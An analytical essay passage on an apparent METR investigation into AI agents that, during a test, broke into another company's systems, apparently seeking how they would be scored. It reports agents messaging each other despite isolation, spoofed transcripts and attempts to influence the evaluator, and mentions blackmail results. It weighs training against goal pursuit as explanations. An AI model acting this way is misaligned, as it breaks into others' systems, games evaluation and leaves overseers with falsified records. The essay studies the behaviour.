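noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that the agents seem mainly to have wanted to understand how the test would be scored, a goal nobody had specified. Attributing this motive to the agents also makes sense of a series of odd actions, as an attribution of agency should. Breaking into another company's systems during a test is less strange if the agents were looking for information about the scoring.

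About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, but noze reports that the agents, which should have been isolated, had been exchanging messages, so they are not 700 independent observations. Investigators also have to rely partly on the agents' own records of what they were doing, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. It is also easier to fit a motive to events afterwards than to predict one beforehand.

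Researchers could follow up METR's finding in a sealed simulation by giving some agents a full explanation of the scoring at the start. If the agents had been seeking that information, those given it should stop looking for it. If they carried on, they were either seeking something else or repeating a habit that no longer served a purpose. Kenton and colleagues used the same reasoning when they asked what a mouse would do if the cheese were equally likely to be anywhere.

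A commenter on the investigator's post suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. This may well be right, but it still describes goal-directed behaviour, because it attributes a goal to the system and treats the other actions as means to that goal.

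The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent investigators to find out whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it. If they found a run in which agents earned high scores by working out how the scorer operated, many people would take this as proof that the July agents were only doing what training had made them do.

### Trained behaviour and pursued goals

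Proof that training caused a system's behaviour would not by itself show that the behaviour was only a product of training. An explanation by training describes how the system came to behave as it does, while an explanation by goals describes what the behaviour is now aimed at, and so what the system is likely to do next. Both can be true of the same behaviour, just as a burglar who was taught to pick locks can still be picking them in order to steal.

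Explaining how GPT-OSS-20B moves through its maze takes both its training and its goal. Without training, it could not have read the grid or produced a legal move. But predicting whether it would go left or right also required knowing where the goal was. When Arghal and colleagues reflected the maze, the correct prediction changed too.

The two explanations compete only when the one about training makes a more specific claim, such as that training attached an action so firmly to a cue that the system repeats it wherever the cue appears, whatever the result. The useless key allows a rough comparison. The model picked up the key every time it needed one to open the door, but only 17% of the time in the maze with a key and no door. It took a useless key 67% of the time when the key lay on one of two equally short routes, but taking that key required no extra moves. Whether the model took a key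 therefore seems to have depended largely on whether the key was useful. The rest of its key collecting looks like a habit left over from training, unless collecting keys had become a small goal in itself, as it may have for the network that kept collecting keys after it had run out of chests.

Training is enough to explain the emergent misalignment that researchers have observed so far, because a shift in how a model answers can account for the harmful answers without the model having any aim. The blackmail results are consistent with the models either pursuing a goal or continuing a story. The July incident points more strongly to a goal, because the agents did many things that make sense only as a means to an end, though METR reconstructed that goal afterwards.

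This difference affects which countermeasures would work. METR also wants investigators to ask whether the ones a developer plans would address the root causes. If the agents were repeating a specific habit, training them out of it might be enough. If they were trying to find out how they would be scored, they would look for another route once the one they took in July was blocked.
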